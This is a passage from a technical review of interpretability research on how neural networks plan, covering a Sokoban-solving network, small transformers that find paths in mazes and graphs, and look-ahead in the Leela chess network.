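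The account also explains why the network fails on some large boards and suggests a fix. The network trained on 10-by-10 boards, counting the outer walls. It could solve the backtracking level at 20 by 20 but not at 30 by 30 or 40 by 40, because the activation along a route fades with each square and disappears after 10 to 15. The team multiplied the kernels that update and maintain the hidden state by 1.2, without retraining. The network then solved the level at sizes up to 40 by 40, and the largest zig-zag corridors it could solve went from 15 by 15 to 25 by 25.

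The paper's main text gives the factor for the 40-by-40 level as 1.4, but its more detailed appendix gives 1.2 and shows that a network scaled by 1.4 gets stuck in a loop, unable to backtrack. Scaling only the path channels' kernels worked less well than scaling all the hidden-state kernels. Understanding the mechanism let the team correctly predict what kind of change would help, but they still had to find the right change by trial and error.

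The algorithm seems to arise in more than one training run. In four more networks of the same design, trained from different random starting weights, an automated method found between 28 and 36 channels that carry plans or next moves. All four have extension kernels, and most show clear winner-takes-all connections. The method makes errors, with an F1 score of 73.7 per cent for finding box and player channels.

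The team also traced when the competition between directions appeared during training. They compared *s*, the average weight from a direction's channels to themselves, with *c*, the average weight to other directions' channels:

(*s* − *c*) / (|*s*| + |*c*|)

This index rose from −1 to +1 within the first 19 million of two billion training steps. It reaches +1 as soon as *s* is positive and *c* is negative, however small they are, so it shows only when the pattern first appeared. The weights kept growing long afterwards. This timing fits the earlier finding that most of the benefit from thinking steps appears within the first 70 million training steps.

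The explanation shows clearly how the network finds a route from one box to one target, but it is weakest on the hardest levels, where the network must also push several boxes in the right order along routes that do not block one another. Taufeeque and colleagues cannot explain when the network switches from one box to another, as it sometimes does partway through a route to save walking. Moving the player by one square sometimes changes the plan for no apparent reason. The 21 unlabelled channels seem to matter more on difficult levels, and the team calls them heuristics but does not know what most of them compute.

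### Is it search?

Bush and colleagues concluded from the decoded arrows alone that the network runs something like a parallel bidirectional search. In their handmade levels, routes grew forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, often several at once. Analysis of the weights has since confirmed this part of their description. Bush and colleagues also point out that this kind of search suits Sokoban unusually well, because the boxes and targets are obvious places to start from.

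Search also requires evaluation, and their evidence for it is a set of examples in which the plan changes, apparently for a good reason. In some, the network first plans to send two boxes to the same target, then reassigns one of them when the other has nowhere else to go. In the levels with a trap at the mouth of a corridor, the player's planned path grows backwards from the far box. When the path reaches the entrance, the network stops planning to push the nearer box where it would block the way. Negative activation spreading from walls would not by itself produce either change.

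Taufeeque and colleagues, who doubted in 2024 that the network searches, looked for a value attached to each rival plan. A probe given the whole board could account for 97.7 to 99.7 per cent of the variation in the network's estimate of its future reward, but it could do so just by counting the squares the player would step on. Probes given one square at a time accounted for 41 to 79 per cent, and the team's readings showed no sign of separate values for separate plans.

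They also compared the network with A*, a standard search algorithm that repeatedly expands whichever position looks most promising. If the network searched in a similar way, it should have needed more thinking steps on levels where A* expanded more positions. They found at most a weak correlation. This is poor evidence against search in general, because a network that extends many routes at once, or uses a different heuristic, could need more steps on different levels. They acknowledge that the network may search with another heuristic.

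The 2024 paper also reported no sign that the network represents several plans at once. The later work on the weights found that it does, and that it has a mechanism for choosing between them. The first version of that work therefore described the path channels' activations as analogous to a value function, a measure of how good each option is. It even presented the network as a mesa-optimiser, a trained network that is itself an optimiser.

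The retitled version is more cautious. Its title no longer mentions "search" or "value function", and Taufeeque and colleagues now describe a planning-like algorithm. In the slides *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues say the network has "sort of a value function" but still call it a mesa-optimiser. Adrià Garriga-Alonso is an author of all these papers, including the one by Bush and colleagues, so the disagreement is not between rival groups.

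An experiment in the 2025 version provides the best evidence about what the network evaluates. The team started the network with two unfinished routes already in its activations, one 13 squares long and the other seven, each two squares short of the target. The network chose the longer route, whose activation was stronger on arrival. When the longer route was three squares short and the shorter one still two, it chose the shorter one. The network normally takes short routes because they are finished first, not because the path channels measure length. Yet training penalised every step, so a value function that matched the training reward would have given the seven-square route a higher value in both cases.

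The network therefore meets two parts of the definition of search fairly clearly, because it generates several partial plans and selects among them. It is less clear whether it evaluates them. A route gains strength by connecting to a target and loses it by hitting an obstacle. This tests whether the route is possible, but barely tests how good the result would be. Some textbook search algorithms do no more than this, such as breadth-first search, which explores outwards in all directions and stops at the first route that reaches the goal. By that standard, the network searches for routes for single boxes. Nobody has shown that it does so under the 2024 definition, which also requires comparing predicted outcomes.

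An experiment could settle the narrower question using levels where a box has two open routes, one of which cuts off another box later. The routes would have to match in length, number of turns and time of completion, so that the known kernels favoured neither. If the harmful route weakened before the first push, researchers could trace the change through the weights. A signal that depended on what would happen to the other box, wherever that box stood, would suggest that the network evaluates routes by their consequences. A fixed response to a familiar pattern, such as a box at the mouth of a corridor, would suggest a heuristic. The unlabelled channels would be a natural place to look for either.

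## How do transformers find paths through mazes and graphs?

The small transformers in this section are closer in design to language models than the Sokoban network is. Unlike that network, they have no memory laid out like the board. Their input is a sequence of tokens, so researchers usually give them a maze as a list of connections in random order, and the transformer has to infer from the list how the connections form paths.

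A graph is a set of points, called nodes, joined by links, called edges. In a maze, each cell is a node and each opening between two cells is an edge. In a directed graph, every edge leads only one way. Most of the networks below choose one node of the path per forward pass. This is difficult at forks, where a network must compute within that single pass which branch leads to the goal in order to choose correctly.

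### Maps inside maze-solving networks

In *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers*, Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues (2023) trained two small transformers on mazes written as text, which listed the open connections between cells, then the start, the target and the correct path. They trained the smaller network, with about 1.2 million weights, only on mazes without forks, and the larger one, with 9.6 million, on mazes with forks. On new six-by-six mazes without loops, the larger network wrote exactly the right path 82.4 per cent of the time. Its paths ended at the target 99.2 per cent of the time, so most of its failures reached the target by breaking the rules, for example by passing through a wall.

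The team then trained probes on the activations at a single token, the marker just before the path. By the second layer of the larger network, these probes could reconstruct the maze's layout. The team also found an attention head (one of the units in a transformer layer that copy information between positions) that attended mainly to cells one open step away from the current position. But they did not alter these activations to test whether the network uses the layout.

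*Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* (Spies, Edwards and colleagues, 2024) supplies the missing interventions. It studies two six-layer transformers of about 19 million weights each, Stan and Terry, which solved 96.6 and 94.3 per cent of mazes respectively. They differ mainly in how they track the order of tokens. In the text describing each maze, a semicolon follows each connection between two cells. Three of Stan's eight first-layer attention heads and all four of Terry's copy the names of the two connected cells to that semicolon, so after one layer each semicolon holds one connection.

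The team used sparse autoencoders to find out how the networks store these pieces. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite activations as a combination of a few features from a large set, in the hope that each feature has a single meaning. Terry represents each connection with one feature. Stan uses two, one specific to the connection and one that is active at every semicolon. The team suggests that earlier attempts to edit such maps with probes failed because a probe's direction would mix these two features.

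The team then switched the networks' features for individual maze connections on or off. In one example, they activated the feature for an opening that the maze did not have, and Terry produced a route through it. They tested each connection on about 200 mazes and counted an edit as a success if the network took the path that would be correct in the altered maze. Adding connections generally worked better than removing them. In Stan, adding worked in 35 per cent of cases and removing never worked.

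The failed removals reveal little about Stan's map, because Stan could not solve those mazes even before the edit. They had more connections than any it had seen in training. Surprisingly, Stan could sometimes use an extra connection that the team added to its activations, but it failed when the same connection was added to the input text and made it longer, so its map was evidently more flexible than its processing of the input text.

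These experiments show a world model that affects behaviour, but they don't show search or even a plan, because neither team identified how the network gets from the map to the route. The research agenda *Understanding mesa optimization using toy models* lists possibilities such as building several paths in parallel or discarding dead ends. An image-processing network seemed to solve mazes by discarding dead ends. It repeatedly deleted every cell with only one remaining neighbour, apart from the start and the goal, until only the route was left. Stan and Terry might use either method or a different one. Their mazes had no loops, so each had only one correct route and the networks never had to compare two good ones.

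*From Pixels to BFS* (2026) found that frontier models given pictures of mazes can search in their written output rather than internally, by writing the maze out as a text grid and trying paths in words.

### Climbing back from the goal

Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) explained much more of the route-finding itself in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*. They trained a network with 1.2 million weights and six layers, each with one attention head, to find paths in trees. A tree is a graph that branches out from one node, the root, so that exactly one path leads from the root to any other node. The network reads a tree's edges in random order, followed by the goal and the root, and writes the path from the root to the goal. Each tree had 16 nodes, no node had more than two children, and the goal was always a leaf, a node with no children. After training on 150,000 trees, the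 network wrote the whole path correctly for 99.7 per cent of 15,000 new trees.

Working back from the goal is easier because every node has only one parent, whereas a search from the root may have to try several branches. The network therefore works backward, a method called backward chaining. Its first layer copies the name of each edge's starting node to the position of its end node. A probe at the end node's position could hardly identify the edge before that layer, with an F1 of 0.11 out of 1, but could do so perfectly afterwards. The network also copies the goal to the last position in the text, where it will predict the next node of the path.

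The later layers contain what the team calls deduction heads. A deduction head finds the edge that ends at the most recently found node and copies that edge's starting node to the last position. The next layer repeats this from the new node, so the network climbs one level of the tree per layer. The first layer gathers the edges, so a network with *L* layers can climb *L* − 1 edges, which is five for this network.

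If this account is right, the output of the head in layer *ℓ* should depend only on which node lies *ℓ* − 1 edges above the goal. The team tested this with causal scrubbing, a stricter relative of activation patching. They replaced a head's output with its output on a different tree that had the same node in that place. They then measured how much of the network's performance survived:

(loss after replacement − loss from guessing) / (normal loss − loss from guessing)

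A score of 1 means that the replacement did no harm. On paths of up to five edges, the scores were close to 1. On longer paths, the account still described most of what the first four layers did, but it failed for the last two. Replacing the outputs of those two layers made the network give wrong answers with high confidence, so they must be doing something the account leaves out when the goal is far away.

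Transformers can find a path by joining shorter pieces of it. While the network climbs from the goal, it also climbs from other nodes in the tree and stores the results at tokens it no longer needs, such as commas. These are called register tokens. Suppose the last position holds the path from B through C to the goal, and a register token holds the path from A through E to B. The two pieces overlap at B, so the network can copy the second piece to the last position and move up two levels at once. It computes the stored pieces before it is possible to tell which ones will be useful.

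A probe recovered the expected pieces from the register tokens with an F1 of 92.8 out of 100. Replacing the activations at these tokens with ones from another tree did not affect the network's preference for the right node on paths of up to four edges, and barely changed it on paths of five. On longer paths, the preference fell considerably but did not disappear, because the network also has a fallback.

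When the goal is far away, the model falls back on a rule of thumb, which is to avoid stepping onto a leaf. The last two layers implement this by addition. Each edge raises the score of the node it leaves and lowers the score of the node it enters, except that edges leaving the current node are ignored. For most nodes in the middle of the tree, the two effects roughly cancel. Leaves elsewhere in the tree have no outgoing edges, so their scores fall. If a child of the current node has children of its own, its score rises, because the edge entering it is ignored. The rule doesn't help when both children of the current node have children, but it is often right because a long path in a 16-node tree leaves few nodes for side branches.

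For short paths, the network comes close to having a causally represented plan, since it derives its next step from a stored sequence of nodes that it has yet to visit. It doesn't compare alternatives to find that plan, because a tree has only one path to the goal. The task also makes the first step unusually easy, because a node has different tokens at the start and end of an edge, unlike in ordinary text. The detailed analysis covers only prompts that list the edges from the leaves up to the root, although early checks suggested similar mechanisms for other orders.

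### Merging what each node can reach

In a more general graph, a node can have several parents, so climbing back from the goal can also lead to dead ends. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on directed graphs without cycles. The network receives the edges, a start and a goal, and has to output the next node on a path from the start to the goal. The networks they analysed had six layers with one attention head each, and handled graphs of up to 41 nodes. Unlike most language models, these networks let every token attend to later tokens as well as earlier ones.

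These networks learned to find routes from all the nodes at once. Each node's position stores the set of nodes reachable from that node, starting with its immediate neighbours. In each layer, the node's attention head looks up a node at the edge of this set and adds that node's set to it. If each set covers the nodes within four steps, one merge extends this to eight. The team calls the method path merging. (Brinkmann and colleagues use the same phrase for a different algorithm, which joins the pieces held at register tokens.) A network could equally well store, for each node, the nodes that can reach it.

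To identify the algorithm, the team changed attention weights one at a time to find those that affected the answer. They then altered the input, for example by swapping one node's name for another, to see what information each of these attention steps depended on. They used the results to reconstruct how information flowed from the edge list to the answer. They did this for 2,000 inputs, 100 for each level of difficulty. Path merging could explain almost all the trained networks' answers, but they did not find it in an untrained network using the same analysis.

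This is good evidence that the networks merge paths, but it does not rule out other methods. The analysis discarded attention steps that did not fit the hypothesis, and Saparov and colleagues acknowledge that other algorithms or heuristics may operate alongside path merging. The networks also merged less efficiently than they could have, often using smaller sets than the largest available, presumably because six layers were more than the training graphs required.

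Path merging resembles breadth-first search. It checks whether each neighbour leads to the goal, but not how good the route is. Unlike backward chaining, it does not need to store the route in order. To take the first step, the network only needs to find a neighbour whose set contains the goal.

### One graph, two methods

The following graph suits both methods. It has a start, A, and two branches of equal length:

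- A → B → C → D → E → F
- A → P → Q → R → S → T

The goal is F, so the network should choose B and not P. The heuristic about leaves doesn't help, because both B and P lead to other nodes. The table shows an idealised version of each method, in which every merge uses the largest sets available.

| After layer | Backward chaining: nodes held at the last position | Path merging: nodes B can reach | Path merging: nodes P can reach |
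|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | F | C | Q |
| 2 | F, E | C, D | Q, R |
| 3 | F, E, D | C, D, E, F | Q, R, S, T |
| 4 | F, E, D, C | no change | no change |
| 5 | F, E, D, C, B | no change | no change |
| 6 | F, E, D, C, B, A | no change | no change |

Backward chaining starts at the goal, F, finds E from F, then D from E, and needs all six layers to get back to the current node, A. The chain connects A to F only at that point, with B as the step after A. It never visits the branch through P.

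Path merging needs three layers. After the second, the list at B's position contains C and D, and the list at D's position contains E and F. The third layer adds D's list to B's. B's list now contains the goal, but P's does not. The network does just as much work on the wrong branch, but this takes no extra time because each layer processes all positions in parallel.

If the path were one edge longer, backward chaining at the last position would run out of layers, and the network would have to rely on its register tokens. Path merging could still handle it, because the first layer collects the edges and each of the other five can double the reach, so six layers can cover up to 2⁵ = 32 edges. Trained networks fall short of this limit. A network that Saparov and colleagues trained only on problems that required looking up to 12 steps ahead could also handle 13 and 14 steps, but no more.

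### What depth makes possible

Theorists have asked what transformers could do with the best possible weights. Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, studied depth-first search, which follows one branch until it ends, then goes back to the last fork and tries another. The network writes down every move, including the moves back, so most of this search takes place in text rather than within a forward pass. Two layers are enough, and using two instead of one reduces the growth in the amount of information a layer has to carry from *N*² to *N* log *N*, where *N* is the number of nodes.

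Further layers allow the network to look ahead before each move. In the November 2026 paper, Ma and Sojoudi prove that for every *k* of at least 3, some transformer with *k* layers can look

1 + 2ᵏ⁻³

steps ahead. The formula follows from how they use the layers. The first gathers the edges, and the second records which nodes lie one step away. Each of the next *k* − 3 layers doubles that distance, and the last makes the choice. The extra 1 is the step from the current node to its child. If the network sees that an unvisited child can lead to the goal within this horizon, it moves to such a child. Otherwise it carries on with ordinary depth-first search.

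With six layers, the theorem guarantees a horizon of nine steps, far less than the 32 for ideal path merging. The two numbers are compatible because the theorem doesn't rule out a longer horizon, and the construction uses three of its six layers to prepare and to choose the move. Detecting the goal sooner doesn't guarantee the shortest path or a large saving in the total number of moves.

Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, found an exact limit for a simpler problem, deciding which pairs of nodes are connected by a path. In their simplified transformer, the distance over which connections can be detected can triple with each layer. Suppose the model stores, for each node, a list of the nodes within *r* steps. Two nodes up to 2*r* steps apart have overlapping lists, so the next layer can match them. Copying one node's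 list to the other then adds nodes up to 3*r* steps away. A network with *L* layers can therefore handle distances of up to 3ᴸ, and the team proved that it cannot handle longer ones if its weights are non-negative.

Their trained networks behaved as the theory predicts, even though the team allowed negative weights. Simplified two-layer networks were reliable up to nine steps, and simplified three-layer networks up to 27. An ordinary two-layer transformer also had a nine-step limit.

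| Method | Reach with *L* layers | Reach with six layers | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backward chaining at one position, Brinkmann and colleagues | *L* − 1 | 5 | Found in a trained network |
| Depth-first search with look-ahead, Ma and Sojoudi | 1 + 2ᴸ⁻³ | 9 | Proof that suitable weights exist |
| Ideal path merging, Saparov and colleagues | 2ᴸ⁻¹ | 32 | Best case of a method found in trained networks |
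| Deciding connectivity, Ye and colleagues | 3ᴸ | 729 | Proof for a simplified network |

The figures come from different tests. The networks for deciding connectivity, for instance, receive each node's full list of neighbours and don't have to name a next step. But the table does show that a network with a limited number of layers can still look many steps ahead. A network that extends one chain gains one step per layer, while the look-ahead of a network that combines information from many positions can grow exponentially with the number of layers. Whether training finds the better method is a separate question. Ma and Sojoudi prove that training can find depth-first search, but their proof covers only a two-layer network with a fixed first layer and specially designed examples, not the deeper networks that look further ahead.

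### What it took to train them

The hardest part of Saparov and colleagues' work was finding examples that taught the network to search. They measured the difficulty of an example by its look-ahead, roughly the number of steps that a network must explore before it can tell the right branch from the wrong ones. If *P* is the path to the goal and the *S*ᵢ are the other paths from the start that do not overlap with it, the look-ahead is

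min(|*P*|, maxᵢ |*S*ᵢ|)

where the bars denote length. A goal 10 steps away is an easy problem if every wrong branch ends after two, because the network can rule those branches out.

Randomly generated graphs turned out to be poor teachers. Their look-ahead is usually one or two, and values above six almost never occur. A network trained on them did badly even at five steps, which its training data included. The team then tried star-shaped graphs, in which several chains lead out from the start. A network trained on these coped reasonably well with the hardest test graphs but less well with the random ones. (As *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) points out, they tried star graphs only with networks that can read in both directions.)

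Finally, they built a "balanced" set with equal numbers of examples at every look-ahead up to 20. They gave each graph several long branches and added nodes and edges so that simple cues, such as how many edges a node has, would not reveal the answer. After training on 883 million of these examples, a network was almost perfect on all three kinds of graph. The architecture was the same for all three training sets, so the network trained on random graphs failed to learn search because of its data, not because it was unable to represent a solution.

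Ye and colleagues found a related effect, which their theory explains. They first trained ordinary two-layer transformers on random graphs of 20 nodes. The networks were almost perfect on new graphs of the same kind, but their accuracy fell to nearly zero on graphs made of two separate chains. They had learned a shortcut, predicting that two nodes are connected if both have many edges. Two layers are enough to handle those chains, whose longest path was nine steps, so the failure was not due to a lack of capacity.

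The network learned the shortcut because its training examples were too hard. When a path is longer than a network can follow, the shortcut is the only way to get the right answer, so training strengthens it. Examples within the network's reach weaken it, because the correct method already handles the connected pairs and the shortcut wrongly connects separate ones. After graphs with paths longer than nine steps were removed, the same kind of network learned a method that also worked on separate chains. Examples that are too easy don't work either. A one-layer network, which can reach three steps, failed on three-step chains when its training graphs had paths of at most two steps.

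In both papers, the network learned a general method when the examples were hard enough that shortcuts failed but easy enough for that method to solve. Saparov and colleagues needed harder examples to meet those conditions, while Ye and colleagues needed to remove the hardest. The harder examples were still solvable because a look-ahead of 20 is within the 32 steps that six layers of path merging could cover.

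Even with good data, networks learned less reliably on larger graphs. Saparov and colleagues trained eight-layer networks on graphs of increasing size, using 14 networks with different random starting weights for each size. They trained each network on 236 million examples. The share that reached 99.5 per cent training accuracy fell almost to zero as the graphs grew. The networks probably had enough layers, since eight layers of ideal path merging could cover 128 steps, but training rarely found a solution for the larger graphs.

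Adding parameters did not solve the problem either. On graphs of 31 nodes, larger networks reached an early plateau sooner, but they still made many errors there. The amount of training needed to get past the plateau had no clear relation to network size. The team found similar difficulties in networks designed more like current language models, and in networks that received the edges as sentences such as "If Alex is a wumpus, then Alex is a vumpus."

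They also let networks search step by step, as in a chain of thought. In one version, the network had to continue a depth-first search from a list of the nodes visited so far. This was easier, and three layers were enough for every graph size tested, but training still became harder on larger graphs. Larger networks needed fewer examples, but each example took so much more computation that they used more in total.

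Saparov and colleagues concluded that future transformers would not learn to search if trained in the standard way. That goes well beyond their evidence, which comes from small networks that learned one task from scratch with a limited number of examples. They acknowledge that much larger models might behave differently. They did show that a network with enough layers, enough parameters and suitable data can still fail to learn a method it could represent.

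They suggest that a curriculum, which starts with easy problems and moves on to harder ones, might help. They did not test one, but *Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) provides some theoretical support. It studies a simplified setting in which a transformer explores a tree that it cannot see in advance. After training on trees one level deep, the transformer does not reliably go back up when it has tried all the children of a node further down a deeper tree. A second stage of training on trees two levels deep teaches it to do so, and the result then extends to deeper trees. The proof covers exploration by trial and error, with some weights frozen between stages. It doesn't show that a curriculum would help a network find a long path within one forward pass.

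### Finding the way by distance

The networks in *Spectral Journey* (Cohen, Gromov and colleagues, 2025) seem to use neither chains nor reachable sets. They were two-layer transformers trained to write shortest paths in connected graphs of three to ten nodes. The edges could be followed in both directions, loops were allowed, and the order of edges and names of nodes changed at random. Two layers are too few for backward chaining over long distances, yet the networks scored 99.42 per cent on unseen graphs. One-layer networks could not learn the task.

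A special token marks each edge in the text. After the first layer, the activations at these tokens resemble a map on which edges close together in the graph are also close together. In the second layer, some attention heads attend to the edges that touch the current node, and others to those that touch the target. The team proposes that the network compares the two groups, picks the edge at the current node that is closest to any edge at the target, moves along it, and then repeats the process at the next node.

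The proposed map comes from spectral graph theory, which studies graphs by means of matrices. The first step is to turn the original graph into its line graph, which has a node for every edge of the original and connects two of them if the original edges share an endpoint. Let *A* be the matrix that records which nodes of the line graph are connected, and let *D* be the diagonal matrix that records how many connections each one has. The normalised Laplacian is then

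*D*⁻¹ᐟ² (*D* − *A*) *D*⁻¹ᐟ²

An eigenvector of this matrix is a list of numbers, one for each edge of the original graph, that the matrix only stretches or shrinks. The eigenvectors with the smallest non-zero stretching factors tend to give similar numbers to nearby edges. On a long chain, for example, the one with the smallest such factor runs roughly from negative values at one end to positive values at the other. Several eigenvectors together give each edge a set of coordinates.

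Some evidence suggests that the networks use something like these coordinates. In one network, distances between edges on the learned map had a correlation of 0.92 with distances calculated from four eigenvectors. A graph of ten nodes can have 45 edges, so if the theory is right, a network should need activations with more than 45 dimensions to represent the whole matrix. Networks with 64 dimensions learned the task, but one with 32 did not. With 32 dimensions, a network could learn the task when graphs had at most 15 or 25 edges, but not when the limit was 35. Still, any method that stores something separate for each edge might have a similar limit.

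Cohen and colleagues also wrote the procedure as an ordinary program, which found the shortest path in 99.32 per cent of the test cases. The paper reports that the program needed only one eigenvector to succeed on about 80 per cent of graphs and more on the rest. If the team chose the number for each graph by checking the answer, the score overstates how well the program would do with a fixed number. More importantly, two methods that are both right almost all the time will have similar scores even if they work differently. Knowing whether the program and the network fail on the same graphs would be more informative. The team did not report editing the map to see whether the network changed its route, so the evidence is weaker than for backward chaining.

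If this is right, the network finds good routes without planning them. It may never represent the nodes between its next step and the target. It does look ahead in a broad sense, because its map reflects the structure of the whole graph, but a probe would find no sequence of future steps.

### Why the algorithms differ

These networks all start by bringing together the two ends of each connection. Stan and Terry copy both ends to a semicolon, Brinkmann and colleagues' network copies the start of each edge to its end, and Cohen and colleagues' networks represent each edge at its own marker. The similarity is not surprising, because a transformer that reads a graph as a list of pairs can do little else until it has combined the members of each pair.

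After that, the methods differ, and some of the reasons seem clear. Climbing from child to parent works well in a tree because each node has only one parent, but in a graph where nodes have several parents, the network would have to choose between them. A two-layer network has too few layers for a long chain of steps, though on graphs of at most ten nodes it can manage with a map of distances. Path merging may be easier for a network with attention in both directions, because merging at one node may require an edge that comes later in the list. The training data also differed, since the balanced set penalized shortcuts while the random 16-node trees rewarded the heuristic about leaves.

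None of these studies changed one factor at a time, so we can't say which mattered most. An obvious experiment would be to train the same six-layer transformer on trees, on general directed graphs and on shortest paths, with and without access to later tokens, and then look for all three mechanisms in each case. Cohen and colleagues suggest studying the relation between a model's depth and the algorithm it learns.

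For now, a transformer's ability to find paths is poor evidence about how it finds them. Brinkmann and colleagues say it is unclear whether large language models use similar mechanisms for the same task. A difference in mechanism would matter to anyone who hoped to read a model's intentions from its activations. A probe for upcoming nodes should work on the network that climbs trees, at least when the goal is near. In a network that merges paths, the probe might find only which places can be reached, but not the order in which the network will visit them. In a network that follows distances, it might find nothing, even though the network would still be heading for the goal.

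## Does look-ahead appear in a network trained to win at chess?

Researchers trained the Sokoban and path-finding networks to study them, whereas the open-source project Leela Chess Zero (Leela) trains its networks to win at chess, without trying to make them easy to study. The Leela network that researchers have examined most closely for look-ahead has 15 layers and 109 million parameters (a later team puts it at about 95 million), roughly the size of the smallest GPT-2 language model. Its task is as narrow as a small planner's, but it is several times larger than any of the networks above.

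In tournaments, a Leela network works with a conventional search program. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) reports that this combination, with newer networks, has won several online tournaments against fields that included Stockfish, usually considered the strongest chess program. To study what happens inside the network, researchers switch the search off and take the move the network rates highest after one forward pass. A bot that played this way, with a slightly smaller network, reached ratings above 2,600 on the website Lichess, below the best human players but far above most amateurs. From here on, "Leela" means the network without the search.

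### Training on the results of a search

For each position, the network produces a policy, which gives every legal move a probability, and a value, which estimates the chances of a win, a draw and a loss. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, describe how the search uses both to create training data. It builds a tree of possible continuations, adding one position at a time. At each position on the way down the tree, it follows the move *a* that maximises

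*Q*(*a*) + *c* · *P*(*a*) · √*N* / (1 + *n*(*a*))

Here *Q*(*a*) is the average evaluation of the positions already reached through move *a*, *P*(*a*) is the policy's probability for that move, *n*(*a*) is the number of times the search has tried it, and *N* is the total number of tries for all moves from the same position. The first term favours moves that have turned out well, the second favours moves that have a high policy probability and have rarely been tried, and *c* sets the balance between them. When the search reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the search uses the result to update *Q* for every move that led there.

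The search usually stops after several hundred visits. The share of visits each move received, *n*(*a*)/*N*, then becomes the policy's training target. Training therefore pushes Leela's network to predict in one forward pass the result of an explicit search that takes hundreds of evaluations.

Leela was trained on the results of a search at each position, which weakens any analogy with text prediction. Some of the people who wrote a language model's pretraining text planned what they were writing, but nobody ran a search at every word and trained the model on the outcome. Leela's training rewarded look-ahead much more directly. However, the policy target covers only the immediate move, not the later moves that made it good. If the network represents those later moves, it learned to do so without having them as targets.

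### A later move on its own square

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) looked for such representations in Leela, a transformer that treats the 64 squares of the board as its tokens. Leela computes a move's final score only from the activations at the squares where the piece starts and lands. The team guessed that Leela would also store information about future moves at the squares those moves involve.

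The researchers started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with one winning move and a known best line of play. They kept a puzzle only if Leela gave at least 50 per cent probability to each of the player's moves in that line, while a much weaker network with 390,000 parameters gave none of them more than 10 per cent. The opponent's reply also had to be fairly obvious, which left about 22,500 puzzles. In one of them, White gives up a knight on g6, a pawn captures it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. The paper counts each player's turn as a move, so the rook move is the third.

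For each puzzle, the team altered the position slightly, for instance by removing a pawn, in a way that spoiled Leela's best move but hardly changed the weaker network's output. Then they patched activations from the altered position into the original, one square and one layer at a time. In layer 10, patching the square where the third move would land lowered the log odds of the right first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50 per cent to 13. Patching the most influential square in each puzzle, apart from the altered square and the landing squares of the first and third moves, lowered the log odds by only 0.55, which would reduce 50 per cent to about 37.

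In later layers, the square where the first move lands mattered most, so something must carry information there from the square of the third move. The twelfth attention head in layer 12 often does this. A head has 4,096 attention weights, one for each ordered pair of squares. Setting the single weight that links these two squares to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10 per cent of puzzles, a much larger effect than removing the other 4,095 weights together. In most puzzles the effect was smaller, so Leela must also move this information in other ways.

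Another experiment makes it less likely that the square matters for a reason unrelated to the later move, such as being next to the enemy king. The team found 78 heads whose attention follows the way a knight, bishop or rook moves. They blocked information leaving the third move's landing square, but only in the heads for the type of piece that would land there. In 60 per cent of the puzzles with longer lines, this lowered the log odds of the first move by at least 1.5. Blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect. Leela's choice of first move therefore depended on what that piece could do from a square it had not yet reached.

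Finally, a simple probe given the square where the first move would land predicted where the third would land with 92 per cent accuracy. The same kind of probe reached 15 per cent on a copy of Leela with random weights.

Together, these results are good evidence of look-ahead. The Sokoban experiments went further, because researchers rewrote a planned move and the network carried out the new one. Jenner and colleagues made the right first move less likely by damaging the information about the later move, but they did not substitute a different plan.

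### What the choice of puzzles allows

Selecting puzzles this way makes sense for finding out whether Leela ever looks ahead. If Leela fails a puzzle, there is no reason to expect its activations to contain the best line, and if a tiny network solves the puzzle, rules of thumb are probably enough. But we can't infer from the results how often Leela looks ahead in ordinary games, and Jenner and colleagues do not claim that it does so in every position.

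A puzzle may not require look-ahead just because the weaker network fails it. Leela has almost 300 times as many parameters, so it could solve the puzzle by recognising patterns that the weaker network misses. Selecting puzzles that the weaker network fails makes look-ahead more likely, but the interventions are needed to show that Leela uses it.

The filter also raised the share of puzzles in which the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because the player has sacrificed a piece and the opponent takes it. These made up 47 per cent of the original puzzles and 83 per cent of those kept. Most of the effects were considerably weaker in the other 17 per cent, where the single weight in the layer-12 head mattered less than the other 4,095 combined. The most striking result therefore depends largely on captures of this kind.

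### Longer lines and alternatives

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, sorted the puzzles by which moves land on the same square and found that Leela processes the groups differently. The layer-12 head matters most when the opponent captures on the first move's square and the third move goes elsewhere. When all three moves land on different squares, no single head stands out. The layer-12 head is also more active in lines that end in checkmate, while another head in the same layer is more active in lines that don't.

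Cruz also tested longer lines, including about 2,200 puzzles with seven-move solutions (four moves by the player and three by the opponent). Patching the landing square of the fifth move had a clear effect in some groups of puzzles and almost none in others. For the seventh move, the effect was small, and a probe did only slightly better on Leela than on a random network. Cruz concludes that seven moves is near Leela's limit. The evidence for the seventh move is weak and limited to some positions, so it doesn't show that Leela can reliably look seven moves ahead.

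The same patterns of squares seem to matter whether they occur at moves one to three, three to five or five to seven. This suggests that Leela reuses one mechanism at different distances. The results could also reflect sophisticated pattern matching, and Cruz says the experiments can't definitively distinguish that from true planning.

Jenner and colleagues followed only one line of play in each puzzle. To test whether Leela looks ahead along several, Cruz searched four million puzzles for positions where it gave substantial probability to two first moves, each leading to its own clear continuation, and found about 600. Patching the third move's square in one line often made Leela more likely to choose the first move of the other line. Leela evidently holds information about both lines. But the probabilities of all moves add up to one, so a patch that lowers one move's probability will tend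 to raise the other's, even if the network never compares the two moves.

*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, by Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), suggests that the network mostly works on candidate moves separately. The researchers broke a newer Leela network's computation into features, much as a sparse autoencoder does. They then picked out the 100 most influential features for each of the two leading moves in a position. On average, only 7 per cent of the combined set belonged to both moves. When the network strongly preferred one move, the overlap fell below 2 per cent.

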